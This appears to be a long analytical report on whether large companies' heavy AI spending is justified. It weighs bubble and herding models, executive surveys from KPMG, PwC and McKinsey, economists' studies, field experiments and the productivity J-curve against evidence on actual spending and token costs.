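*Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* models how herding might end. Managers keep bad projects going because closing one would hurt their reputations. When a shock forces some companies to close projects, managers at unaffected companies close their own bad projects too, because they will attract less blame. Spending could therefore look steady for years and then fall suddenly. If AI spending works like this, BCG's 94% is a poor guide to what companies would do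 in a crash, because a crash would give every chief executive an excuse to stop at the same time.

A manager's desire to protect their reputation explains the spending but does not justify it to shareholders. In the example, the second manager has a good personal reason to invest even if the investment is a bad bet for the company.

### Riding the bubble

Some people knowingly buy into a bubble, hoping to profit before it bursts. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models investors who realise at different times that a share price is too high. None knows whether they realised before or after most of the others. The price collapses only when enough of them sell, so each has a reason to hold on while it rises and try to sell just before the rest.

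In the model's simplest case, the price grows at a rate g after its true value has slowed to the ordinary interest rate r. After t years, the share of the price that is bubble is:

1 − e^(−(g − r)t)

With growth of 20% a year and an interest rate of 5%, about 26% of the price is bubble after two years. An investor who stays for another month gains roughly 1.25% more than from a safe investment, but loses 26% if the crash comes. Staying is worthwhile if the chance of a crash that month is below about 5%, even if the investor is certain that a crash will come eventually.

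Timing a bubble is difficult. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology shares were overvalued in 2000 but stayed in too long. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said. He resigned that April after heavy losses. The Tiger fund refused to buy technology shares because it considered them overvalued, and it closed when its returns could not keep up with those of its rivals. Its closure also shows that a fund can fail by standing apart from the crowd even when it is right about a bubble.

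The strategy works because an investor can sell. In slides on bubbles, Brunnermeier calls the option to resell "crucial" for speculative bubbles. An insurer that has fitted a claims system to its own records cannot sell that system at the top of the market, and it cannot sell its staff's training at all. Pindyck notes that even new computers resell for much less than they cost. AI buyers therefore cannot profit by selling just before a crash, and they have little reason to own AI merely because others are enthusiastic.

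Some companies can benefit from a bubble. An AI supplier can issue new shares while its share price is high, and an AI buyer might do the same if investors reward it for talking about AI. A buyer can also use AI tools that suppliers sell below cost, for as long as the suppliers' investors tolerate the losses. A chief executive who wanted to use these tools would sign short contracts, avoid buying servers and keep the option of returning to the old system.

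KPMG's figures don't fit that strategy especially well, because most of the companies were paying for AI partly from budgets for long-lived assets. But some of the chief executives who had "adapted their approach" may have moved to shorter contracts. The chance to profit while a bubble lasts can justify an investor's decision to hold AI shares. For most companies that buy AI, the same reasoning justifies using cheap tools while they last, but not building anything that would be worth having only if the boom continued.

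### Confidence in one's own company

A chief executive may think that many companies will waste money on AI but that theirs won't. Overconfident chief executives should expect to beat their competitors, but the March survey's growth figures show no sign of that. In the survey, 86% were confident in their industry's growth, slightly more than in their own company's. Far fewer were confident in the US economy's growth, but chief executives know their company's orders and plans far better than the economy's prospects, which could explain much of the gap.

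In the Dataiku survey, 56% of chief executives believed that competitors had stronger AI strategies than their own. That counts against overconfidence as an explanation for the spending and fits rivalry better, since a chief executive who thinks a competitor is ahead has a reason to spend more.

People can be too optimistic about a project without thinking that they are better than their rivals. In BCG's survey, 62% of chief executives were confident that AI would pay off, compared with 48% of non-technical executives below top management. BCG suggested that chief executives might have a "blind spot" about how hard it is to embed AI in a company, while people closer to the daily work see the problems. It also suggested that people feel better about changes they have a say in. Executives who expect to lose their jobs if AI fails may also be reluctant to admit doubts, even in a survey.

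Modest optimism can make a bad project look good. If the true chance of success in the $10 million trial is 15% and the project is still worth $100 million, the trial loses $2.5 million on average. A chief executive who puts the chance at 30% will expect to gain $5 million and approve it. The mistake would be hard to spot afterwards, because even at 30% most such trials fail.

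## What companies have got for their AI spending

KPMG's March survey found that returns on generative AI had met expectations at 64% of the companies, exceeded them at 20% and fallen short at 16%. Yet on the day KPMG published those figures, Walsh told Axios that most companies were neither getting a return on their AI nor able to see one.

A chief executive who expected an AI project to lose money for two years can truthfully answer "at expectations" while it is losing money as planned. KPMG's table has no option for "too early to say", and its three shares add up to 100%, so anyone still waiting for results had to choose one of the three answers. The question also asked about "returns and value", so answers could reflect benefits that never appear in the accounts, such as quicker replies to customers.

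The 57% of companies that had adapted their measures of return may also have made AI look better by doing so. Suppose a company spends $2 million on an AI tool that saves each of its 1,000 employees an hour a week. If the company values an hour at $50 and counts 48 working weeks, the tool is worth $2.4 million a year, a return of 20%. But if the employees use the extra hour for work that neither raises sales nor lowers costs, the financial return is −100%. Counting saved hours is reasonable, since they may be useful later, but a company that counts them can report success in the survey even if it has lost money on AI.

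The respondents had usually approved the spending themselves, so choosing the negative option in KPMG's table, "Below expectations for the amount you have invested", came close to admitting a mistake. Walsh was talking about other people's companies, so he didn't face that pressure. He may also have been thinking of smaller companies than the ones KPMG surveyed.

The 84% figure is therefore good evidence that few large companies were disappointed enough to stop, but not that they were making money from AI.

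### When chief executives expect a return

KPMG's larger yearly surveys show how long US chief executives were prepared to wait for a return on AI spending. Treasury News Network's *US CEOs bet on AI* gives the results for two years.

| Expected wait for a return on AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 1% | 21% |
| One to three years | 21% | 69% |
| Three to five years | 68% | 9% |

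In 2025, 78% of KPMG's respondents expected to wait at least a year for a return on their AI spending. KPMG began the March survey less than six months after asking them. If the two groups had similar expectations, most of the March respondents were not yet expecting a return, so having none would have been "at expectations".

The change between the two years is too large to be chance. The passage of time could explain part of it, since a project due to pay off in three and a half years would be due in two and a half a year later. But if the 68% in 2024 had been spread evenly between three and five years, half of them, or 34%, should still have been in that band a year later, and only 9% were. Chief executives may have become more optimistic as the tools improved, or moved to smaller projects with quicker results. Some may also have taken "return" to mean the first visible benefit and others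 the full recovery of the cost, which can come years later.

These shorter timetables make disappointment more likely. A chief executive surveyed in 2024 could have gone until 2029 without a return and still been on schedule, but most of the 2025 respondents would need one by the autumn of 2028.

### What executives report

Surveys about specific financial effects are more useful than surveys about expectations. In its January survey, PwC (2026) asked chief executives how AI had affected their companies' revenue and costs over the previous 12 months. Of those surveyed, 30% said AI had increased revenue, 26% said it had reduced costs, and 22% said it had increased costs. Both higher revenue and lower costs were reported by 12%, so 44% had at least one of these benefits.

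None of these figures measures return on investment. A company that gained $1 million of revenue from a $5 million system would count among the 30% reporting revenue gains. PwC's respondents led much smaller companies than KPMG's did. Only 28% of them led companies with revenue of $1 billion or more, and 30% led companies with no more than $100 million. PwC weighted the answers by the size of each country's economy, which KPMG did not need to do because it surveyed only the US.

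PwC surveyed 351 of the same chief executives again between 15 May and 22 June 2026. In PwC's *CEO confidence holds as AI gains shift* (2026), 18% reported lower costs, 4% higher revenue and 9% both, so 31% reported some benefit. PwC compares this with "about one-third" in late 2025, rather than 44%, and sees little change. Weighting may explain the difference between the two earlier figures.

About half (51%) of the 351 chief executives changed their answer between positive, neutral and negative effects in roughly eight months. PwC interprets this as AI's benefits shifting from one company to another. It could also mean that chief executives are unsure what AI is doing and answer differently each time. If a third of answers were positive, half neutral and a sixth negative both times, and each person's two answers were unrelated, about 61% would change category. The actual figure is not far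 below that, so one chief executive's answer is weak evidence about their company.

The consulting firm McKinsey surveys a wider range of people. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is based on a survey of 1,719 people at all levels of seniority, conducted between 4 May and 8 June. They came from 97 nations, and 36% worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. When McKinsey asked whether AI had contributed to their organisation's EBIT (earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of operating profit), 37% said it had. The previous year's figure was 39%, according to Harvard University's Belfer Center, but a two-point difference could easily be chance.

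Profits had not changed even though companies were using more AI. The share of organisations using it on a large scale rose from 38% to 44% in a year. Among those with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share using AI agents on a large scale rose from 27% to 40%. But 80% of individuals who used AI at work said it had made them more productive. An employee who finishes a report in two hours instead of four is more productive, but the employer pays the same salary and gains only if the employee uses the spare time for something useful.

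Savings within single departments were more common than effects on total profit. About 41% of respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management reported lower costs there, usually by 10% or less. A cut of that size in one department can be too small to notice in the whole company's accounts.

Tinkoff and colleagues call about 6% of respondents "high performers" because they attributed at least 5% of their organisation's EBIT to AI and described its value as significant. Even these organisations may not have earned a good return. At BCG's average rate, a company with $1 billion of revenue would spend $17 million on AI. If its operating profit were $100 million, 5% of that would be $5 million. A respondent could have meant the gain before or after subtracting the cost of the AI. The company made a 29% return if the $5 million is what remains after that cost, but lost $12 million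 if it is the gain before it.

In 2025 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 95% of companies had got no return from generative AI. This is the figure most often quoted against AI, and the Belfer Center points out that it rested largely on survey data. The team had interviewed people from 52 organisations, collected 153 questionnaires at industry conferences and reviewed about 300 publicly announced projects. It estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a particular business task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

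Of the organisations studied, 20% ran a pilot and 5% succeeded, which is a quarter of those that ran one. The popular claim that 95% of pilots fail does not follow, because the 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot. General chatbots did much better, with about 40% of organisations putting them into use. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to returns in late 2026 because the sample was small, the window for seeing effects was about six months, and the tools dated from early 2025 or before.

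### Surveys by economists

Central banks and universities, which don't sell advice on AI as KPMG, PwC and McKinsey do, have run surveys with more careful methods. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about their own companies between November 2025 and January 2026. In the American and British surveys, staff recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their positions and did not pay them. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who made up as much as 80% of respondents in one estimate the paper cites.

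Economists who surveyed executives found that 69% of companies used AI, but 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The executives chose from five bands to describe the effect, and the economists assigned each band a value, such as 2.5% for a small gain and 7.5% for a large one. The average gain across all companies was 0.29%. If all of it came from the 11% that saw some effect, those companies gained about 2.6% on average.

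The same executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years, and the Americans expected about 2.3%. Still, 60% of all respondents expected no effect. Many of their companies were small, and the German survey was open to firms with a single employee. KPMG's respondents ran much larger companies, and Yotzov and colleagues found that larger companies expected bigger gains.

A second American survey helps explain how satisfied chief executives and missing returns can go together. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, questioned nearly 750 finance executives, also around the end of 2025. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker. They also asked separately how AI had changed revenue and the number of employees, and worked out what those two answers implied:

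implied productivity gain = effect of AI on revenue − effect of AI on employment

For example, if AI raised revenue by 0.5% and reduced employment by 0.1%, the implied gain is 0.6%, which was the average for 2025. But when asked directly, the same executives put the gain at 1.8%.

| Average gain in productivity from AI | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What finance executives reported directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
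| What their answers on revenue and jobs implied | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think much of the gap arises because work improves before customers pay for the improvement. They point out that the gain executives perceived in 2025 matches the gain those executives expected to show up in 2026. On that view, Walsh was describing the lower row, while the satisfied chief executives were thinking of the upper one.

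Alternatively, executives may overestimate what AI does when they think about it in general, and be more realistic when they have to name an effect on sales or jobs. The 2026 column can't be used to determine which explanation is right, because it contains forecasts by the same people.

### Evidence from company accounts

Financial accounts are harder to distort than opinions, but they do not show what a company would have earned without AI. Companies that adopt AI tend to be larger and faster-growing already, so comparing them with all other companies would overstate the benefits of AI.

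In August 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of more than 17 million ChatGPT messages from over 1,500 organisations. Its revenue figures dated from before the employees began using ChatGPT, according to a clarification added to Forlini's *Buried in OpenAI's latest research* (2026). The analysis therefore shows only that companies with high revenue per employee did not go on to use ChatGPT more, not what they gained from it. Allwork.Space's *More AI Use Isn't Translating Into More Revenue Per Employee* (2026) reported that heavy users of ChatGPT had no higher revenue per employee than light users, and mistakenly took this as a challenge to the idea that AI improves financial results.

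*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that American firms that used AI in more parts of the business performed better. This is the right comparison to make, but it doesn't show that AI improved performance, because firms that are doing well can also afford to use more of it.

*Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes* (2026), by Rice of the Central Bank of Ireland and Guerrini of the European Central Bank, compares the results of companies that adopted AI with those of similar companies that did not, up to the end of 2025. Rice and Guerrini used a language model to search the transcripts of about 340,000 calls between listed companies and investors for signs that a company was actually using AI. They counted a company as an adopter once they found such signs in two consecutive quarters. They then paired 1,296 adopters with companies in the same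 sector that had similar size, growth and margins but had never adopted AI.

The table shows the difference between adopters and their matches in percentage points, with the 95% interval worked out from the published standard errors.

| | Before ChatGPT's release | After ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue growth | −1.8 (−3.1 to −0.4) | +0.7 (−0.9 to +2.4) |
| Yearly growth in revenue per employee | −1.4 (−2.7 to −0.2) | +1.6 (−0.1 to +3.3) |
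| Yearly employment growth | −0.3 (−1.2 to +0.5) | −0.7 (−1.3 to −0.1) |
| Profit margin (EBITDA) | −0.4 (−2.9 to +2.0) | +2.2 (−0.1 to +4.5) |

Before late 2022, companies that adopted AI did worse than similar companies. Since then their revenue per employee has grown faster, though the uncertainty range for the difference just includes zero. Part of the change comes from hiring fewer people, so it is less clear that AI helped them sell more.

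The result for profit margins needs more caution, though it looks impressive. The margins are based on EBITDA, which is profit before interest, taxes and the cost of wear on long-lived assets. A company that buys $10 million of AI servers records almost none of that cost in its EBITDA, so its margin can rise even if the servers never pay for themselves. The adopters' margins were also moving differently from those of the companies they were matched with before they adopted AI. Rice and Guerrini acknowledge that talking about AI to investors is not the same as using it.

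For Europe, *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, gives a larger estimate: adopting AI raises output per worker by 4% in the short run, with no loss of jobs. The paper uses data on more than 12,000 European and American firms. To separate cause from effect, it predicts each European firm's use of AI from how many similar American firms use it. A European firm's own success cannot affect what American firms do, so this removes the main way that success could be mistaken for a benefit of AI. The estimate would still be misleading if the same industries were booming on both continents for other reasons.

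The 4% gain came with more capital per worker, so companies also spent more on equipment and software. If that extra capital costs as much as the extra output is worth, the owners are no better off even though workers produce more. The gains were concentrated in medium and large firms, which is encouraging for companies like those in the March survey.

### Field experiments

Randomly assigning who gets AI is the most convincing way to measure its effects. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) distinguishes laboratory trials, which isolate a mechanism under controlled conditions, from field trials, which show how people behave in their real work. Field trials are the better evidence for a chief executive, though most measure task performance. According to Rice and Guerrini's summary, AI raised productivity by about 15% in customer support, and programmers with AI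 completed 26% more tasks. These trials used tools from several years ago, and newer ones can do far more of the work. But completing 26% more programming tasks does not raise profit by 26%, and may not raise it at all if customers don't want the extra features.

Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured sales directly in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*. A large cross-border online retailer ran seven randomised experiments between September 2023 and June 2024, some with tens of millions of users or products. Each compared a business process with and without generative AI, while prices stayed the same.

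A chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought anything raised sales by up to 16.3%. AI-written product descriptions and better handling of search queries mostly added 2–3%. Using AI in advertising made no detectable difference to sales. Shoppers without the chatbot had no live help, so a retailer that already employs people to answer such questions should expect a smaller gain in sales, though it might save on wages.

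Four of the uses together added about $5 of sales per consumer per year. Shoppers did not return more goods or give lower ratings, so the extra sales were probably not just purchases people regretted. For every 100 million consumers, that is about $500 million of sales a year, but the retailer passes much of that on to the sellers on its platform. If it kept 10 cents on the dollar, it would earn $50 million before paying for the AI, and the economists don't report what the AI cost. One of them worked for the retailer and two had been its consultants, so they knew the business well but were not entirely independent of it.

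*Mapping AI into Production*, a trial with 515 fast-growing startups, reports the largest effect. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of the startups how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. This group found 44% more uses for AI than the rest, were 18% more likely to win paying customers and had 1.9 times the revenue. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment.

Both groups could use AI, so the trial measures the value of knowing where to use it. The average also doesn't show how unevenly the startups benefited, with the largest revenue gains in the top tenth. For example, if nine firms earn $10,000 each and a tenth earns $110,000, their total revenue is $200,000. If only the tenth firm's revenue rises, to $290,000, the total is 1.9 times as high, but the typical firm has gained nothing. An insurer with 20,000 employees also can't reorganise in a week, as a startup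 with a dozen can.

The experiments are strong evidence that AI can bring in money when a company uses it in the right place. They are much weaker evidence on whether large companies have found those places, or whether the gains cover the cost of all their AI projects, including the failed ones. The mid-2026 surveys are more relevant to those questions, though their methods are weaker, and only a minority of the companies surveyed reported a financial benefit. Accenture's figure of 25% of leaders with widespread value from AI is consistent with this.

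### The productivity J-curve

Returns from AI may come later. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argued that a technology with many uses, such as electricity or AI, pays off only after companies have redesigned jobs, retrained staff and organised their data. This work takes paid hours, but accounts and official statistics mostly leave out the assets it creates. Measured productivity therefore falls during the work and rises later, when companies benefit from those assets, forming a J shape on a chart.

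Suppose an insurer has 100 claims staff who process 100,000 claims a year. It takes ten of them off their normal work for a year to rebuild the process around AI. The insurer processes 90,000 claims that year with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls 10%, although the ten have produced something valuable. A survey at the end of that year would find only the loss. If the new process then lets all 100 staff handle 105,000 claims a year, the insurer makes up the lost claims in two years and is ahead after that.

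Economists call assets of this kind intangible capital. The error from leaving them out is roughly:

error in measured productivity growth ≈ (share of output earned by intangible capital × growth of that capital) − (intangible investment as a share of output × growth of that investment)

Early on, companies might put 3% of output into such investment and raise it by 50% a year, while the capital they have built earns only 1% of output and grows by 60% a year. Measured productivity growth would then be 0.9 percentage points too low (0.6 − 1.5 = −0.9), enough to hide a real improvement. Years later, investment might have stopped growing while the capital earns 6% of output and grows by 10% a year. Measured productivity growth would then be 0.6 points too high.

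In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for this pattern in US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. Businesses that used more AI were less productive at first, by about 1.3% for each standard deviation of AI use. The estimated productivity loss was around 44% among businesses that were only just willing or able to adopt AI, but the researchers do not regard that as typical.

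The losses were real, not just a matter of measurement. Half-finished goods piled up, and factories bought robots and cut jobs. At older factories, about half the loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well. By 2021, early adopters were growing faster on average, especially the younger ones.

This is the best direct evidence for the J-curve in AI, but it covers only businesses that survived the dip. A chief executive deciding whether to invest has to allow for the chance that their company won't. The evidence also concerns AI from 2017 to 2021, including systems that inspect products or predict demand. Such systems often require changes to machinery, while an office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon. The dip may therefore be shallower for chatbots, but perhaps not for larger changes such as redesigning a claims department around AI agents, which is closer to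 rebuilding a production line.

Rice and Guerrini found a change around the release of ChatGPT that also looks like a J-curve, and they partly interpret it that way. But the tools changed at the same time, so companies may have started to gain because their earlier investments had matured or because the new AI was better than the old.

### What would count against the J-curve

In its first year, an AI project that will never pay off looks the same as one at the bottom of a J-curve, where returns dip before they rise. Anyone defending a disappointing investment can ask for more time, so the J-curve explanation is useful only if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

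It predicts that companies that have reorganised will earn more from AI than those that have only bought the tools. The evidence so far fits this prediction. Nearly three quarters of McKinsey's high performers had fundamentally redesigned the way they work, compared with a quarter of the others. However, well-run companies may be better at both redesigning work and making profits, and McKinsey, as a consulting firm that sells redesign, has a reason to stress the connection. The evidence would be stronger if companies that reorganised in 2024 pulled ahead of similar companies over the following years.

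Companies' results should also improve steadily after the dip. PwC's second survey doesn't show that, since half of its chief executives changed category within eight months and the share reporting a benefit hardly moved. McKinsey's figure, which stayed at 37%, is also hard to reconcile with steady improvement. New users entering the dip could be offsetting the gains of earlier ones, but that becomes less plausible each year, because nearly nine in ten organisations in McKinsey's survey already use AI regularly.

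The finance executives' forecasts offer an earlier test. If delay explains the gap between perceived and implied productivity, the implied gain for 2026 should be about 1.8%. If it is still about 0.6% while executives say AI has raised productivity by 3%, they are probably overestimating AI's effect.

Profit is also an imperfect test, because competition can force a company to pass the gains from a successful reorganisation on to customers as lower prices. The number of claims handled per employee would still show whether the reorganisation had worked.

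## Whether companies spent as they said they would

The chief executives in the March survey described budgets for 2026, and as of early December the year had not ended. A proper check would mean asking the same 100 people in early 2027 what they had spent. For now, the evidence comes from KPMG's other surveys, what AI suppliers earned and what buyers said about their bills.

### KPMG's quarterly figures

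Each quarter KPMG asks senior leaders of American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion how much they expect to invest in AI over the next 12 months. The latest average in the table comes from *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026), and the earlier ones come from *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Average planned AI spending per company | Change from the previous quarter |
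|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | $114 million | – |
| Second, 2025 | $88 million | −23% |
| Third, 2025 | $130 million | +48% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $124 million | −5% |
| First, 2026 | $207 million | +67% |
| Second, 2026 | $202 million | −2% |

KPMG described the $207 million as nearly double the figure a year earlier. The increase was 82%, but the same comparison for the second quarter gives 130%, because the figure for that quarter of 2025 was so low. Large companies mostly set their budgets once a year, so swings this big from one quarter to the next suggest something other than budgets was moving the average.

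The big jump also came too early to show what happened after the March survey. KPMG collected the answers behind it between 17 February and 17 March, according to its *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026). Polling for the March survey ended on 17 February. Only the second-quarter figure, from late April and May, is clearly later, and it hardly changed.

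THE Journal's *Survey* (2026) reports that companies in KPMG's worldwide third-quarter survey planned to spend an average of $210 million on AI, up from $186 million in the first quarter. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026) states that the 2,131 leaders answered between 23 July and 26 August. The second-quarter average was $188 million, so nearly all of the increase came over the summer, when the average rose by 12%. American plans may not have risen at the same rate, because the gap between the two averages varies. The American average was $21 million above the worldwide one in the first quarter and $14 million above it in the second.

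### How much of the jump was real

The number of Americans who answered went from 130 in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 237 and then 204. The 130 is uncertain because it comes from the text of KPMG's *AI at Scale* (2026), but the tables at the end of that release cover 305 people. The tables also show 46% of leaders expecting AI agents to lead projects, compared with 44% in the text, so KPMG seems to have used two different samples in one release.

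A few very large companies can raise an average substantially. One company planning to spend $5 billion adds $21 million to the average of 237 companies, so four such companies would account for the whole $83 million increase. KPMG called the $202 million a weighted average but did not use that term for the $124 million. If the weighting was new in 2026, it could have raised the American figure without any company changing its plans.

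The margin of error for a change between two averages depends on how widely companies differ. If d is the standard deviation in each survey and n the number of respondents, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(d₁²/n₁ + d₂²/n₂)

KPMG's releases don't give the standard deviations. If each is twice the average, which is plausible when a few companies spend far more than the rest, the margin for the jump is $68 million, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the jump. If each is three times the average, the margin is $102 million, and chance could explain the whole jump.

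By the same formula, with standard deviations of twice the average, the margin of error for the change between the first and second quarters of 2026 is about $76 million. American companies could have raised or cut their plans by $50 million each, and the survey might not have detected the change. The worldwide samples are much larger, but their margin is still about $24 million, the same as the rise from the first quarter to the third.

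Other answers in the American survey changed too quickly to be believable. The share of organisations deploying AI agents fell from 42% to 26% in the last quarter of 2025, then rose to 54% in the next. The share of leaders who named skills gaps as a top barrier to showing a return rose from 25% to 62% over the same winter. Companies cannot have lost so many skills in three months, so the sample or the questions had probably changed. KPMG's AI chief said the fall in agent deployment "undersells what's actually happening among leaders", but the firm presented the rise as crossing a "tipping point".

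The increase from $124 million to $207 million is also hard to explain because the two surveys, taken three months apart, cover 12-month periods that share nine months. At an even pace, the $124 million plan comes to $93 million for those nine months. To reach $207 million without changing that part of the plan, the average company would have to spend $114 million in the final three months, nearly four times its previous pace. Either companies drastically changed plans they had just made, or KPMG surveyed different companies.

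KPMG's separate industry surveys suggest that part of the increase was real. Between the same two quarters, average planned investment rose by 33% among banks and by 47%, from $101 million to $148 million, among asset managers and private equity firms. But the latter group's average had fallen back to $103 million by the second quarter of 2026, according to KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026). Each industry survey covered 100 people, so the fall could be real or just noise.

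The mix of industries also affects the average, because technology companies planned to spend an average of $294 million. If their share of the main sample rose from 10% to 30%, and all other companies averaged $150 million, the overall average would rise by $29 million even if no company changed its plans.

The best support for a large increase comes from BCG's survey, in which companies also planned to roughly double their AI spending in 2026, to about 1.7% of revenue. At that rate, a company spending $202 million would have revenue of about $12 billion. That is a believable average for KPMG's respondents, since more than a third of them came from organisations with at least $10 billion in revenue. So planned spending for 2026 was probably much higher than for 2025, even if the 67% jump in one quarter was not real.

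### The October survey

In KPMG's October survey, nearly four in five chief executives called AI a top investment priority, but only 9% said current AI models had been transformational in their organisation. With 400 respondents, the confidence interval around that 9% is fairly narrow, from about 7% to 12%.

It sets a high bar, though, because the insurer whose claims system returns 33% a year has made a good investment without transforming anything. Asked about the gap for Marketplace's *CEOs keep spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026), Walsh said that a year earlier companies or investors might have expected an immediate return. They had since learned that they first had to clean up their data and change processes that were often decades old. He also said he had not met a chief executive who doubted that AI would help in time. His explanation fits the J-curve, but it could be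 used to excuse any delay.

The October figure measures something different from March's "nearly 80%". A company that puts 6% of its capital budget into AI but cares more about opening new factories would count in March but perhaps not in October. One that calls AI its top priority but pays for it almost entirely by subscription would count only in October. Spending could also double or halve over several years while both figures stayed near 80%.

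The worldwide edition shows the trend better because KPMG has repeated its question about priorities. In 2025, 71% of chief executives named AI a top priority, up seven points from the year before, according to Business Chief's *KPMG's Global CEO Outlook*. In 2026 the share was 79%, according to EconoTimes' *African CEOs Put AI High on Investment Agendas* (2026). Each of the last two samples had well over 1,000 people, so the eight-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Chief executives also became slightly more hopeful about timing, with 71% expecting a return within one to three years, up from 67%.

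KPMG questioned the 1,400 chief executives in the worldwide survey between 11 August and 21 September, before the autumn fall in AI shares. The Nasdaq 100 did not peak until early October. The executives' answers therefore cannot show whether a 20% fall changed anyone's mind.

Neither the Marketplace interview nor EconoTimes' report mentions a question about a bubble. If KPMG asked one again, the answer got far less attention than in March. The closest substitute is the quarterly survey's question about a recession. In late 2025, 67% of leaders said they would maintain AI spending even if a recession came within 12 months. In early 2026, about four in five said AI would remain a top investment priority in that case. The higher figure doesn't show that commitment had grown, because a company can keep AI as a top priority and still cut its budget. A recession is also a different threat from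 a bubble, since it would hurt a company's sales even if AI shares held up.

### Signs of actual spending

Official statistics are better at showing how many businesses use AI than how much they spend on it. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a very large sample of businesses, most of them small, whether they use AI. An insurer with two chatbot subscriptions would give the same "yes" as one that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. The wording of the question also affects the results. The reported share jumped when the Bureau began asking in late 2025 about AI used in any business function, rather than only in producing goods or services.

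The national accounts measure spending, but they don't separate AI from other technology. Statisticians count purchased servers and software as investment, but most cloud subscriptions as a running cost. An insurer that stopped buying software and started paying for AI by use would appear to be investing less, even if its total bill had doubled. The cloud companies' purchases of servers would still raise the national total. A rise in equipment investment in 2026 is therefore mostly evidence about what AI suppliers spent.

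Payment records avoid both problems. Ramp, which provides company credit cards and pays bills for businesses, tracks how many of its customers pay AI suppliers. But its customers tend to be younger and smaller than the companies KPMG surveyed, and a large bank is more likely to buy AI through a long-term cloud contract than with a card.

The suppliers' own revenue is the strongest sign that buyers spent more, because it reflects what customers paid rather than what they told surveys. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue rose by $75 billion in the first eight months of 2026.

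But many of the buyers were consumers, start-ups or foreign companies. Well over 1,000 American companies have revenue above $1 billion. If they accounted for a quarter of the $75 billion increase, they would have spent an average of less than $19 million more each, under a tenth of the $202 million in KPMG's survey. Revenue at the two developers could therefore rise sharply while the average large company's AI budget changed little.

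The same numbers show that KPMG's respondents must define AI investment broadly. If 1,000 companies each spent $202 million a year, the total would be $202 billion, far more than the two developers earn from all their customers worldwide. Much of the planned money must be for other suppliers, staff, training, consultants and data cleaning.

Surveys of AI use also suggest that activity grew, at least among large companies. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of organisations using AI agents on a large scale grew among those with revenue above $1 billion but stayed flat at 22% among smaller ones. They also found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI coding tools. Spending on those tools partly replaced spending on software from other companies, so AI spending can rise without total technology spending rising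 as fast.

### Bills above budget

Some companies seem to have spent more than they intended. Cawley (2026) reports in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* that in November more than half of businesses said their AI costs were significantly higher than they had expected. Bills had risen even though the price of a token, the small piece of text by which developers charge, had fallen.

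Both can happen because a bill is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens. If an insurer pays half as much per token but uses four times as many, its bill doubles. An AI agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot, since it may read dozens of documents and check its work several times before settling one claim. A company that budgeted for a chatbot and then switched to agents could spend its annual budget by summer.

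Many companies said they responded by cutting back. In EY (2026), a majority of senior American leaders were reconsidering their approach to AI because of token costs. PPC Land's *KPMG finds 49% cut AI agent rollouts when costs outran value* (2026) reports that 49% of the leaders in KPMG's worldwide second-quarter survey said their organisations had narrowed, delayed or paused AI agents when running costs exceeded the value. This bears on the bubble question because a company that drops an agent once it costs too much is treating it as a trial, as the option argument recommends.

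Kelly (2026), in *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'*, reported research by Cloudera in which 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans because of token costs. This is the most dramatic figure but also the weakest evidence. The headline mentioned only the scaling back, but redesigning a plan could just mean sending simple questions to a cheaper model, which might let a company use more AI. Cloudera also sells software for running AI on a company's own machines, so it benefits if buyers worry about paying by the token.

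A company can scale back its planned spending and still spend more than it did the year before. If it spent $10 million in 2025, planned $30 million for 2026 and cut that to $20 million, it has reduced its plan by a third but doubled its spending. Surveys about cuts and suppliers' figures for rising revenue can therefore both be right.

### Controlling the cost

Most large American companies could not see exactly what their AI cost to run. In KPMG's second-quarter survey, 26% of leaders (plus or minus about 6 points) said the running costs were fully visible. 66% had dashboards for monitoring the costs, so at least 40% of organisations had a dashboard that didn't show all of them. In technology companies, 54% of leaders reported full visibility, compared with 31% in banking and 4% in asset management and private equity.

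Leaders who cannot see all of their companies' AI spending have to guess part of it when KPMG asks about the next 12 months, which makes the spending surveys less reliable.

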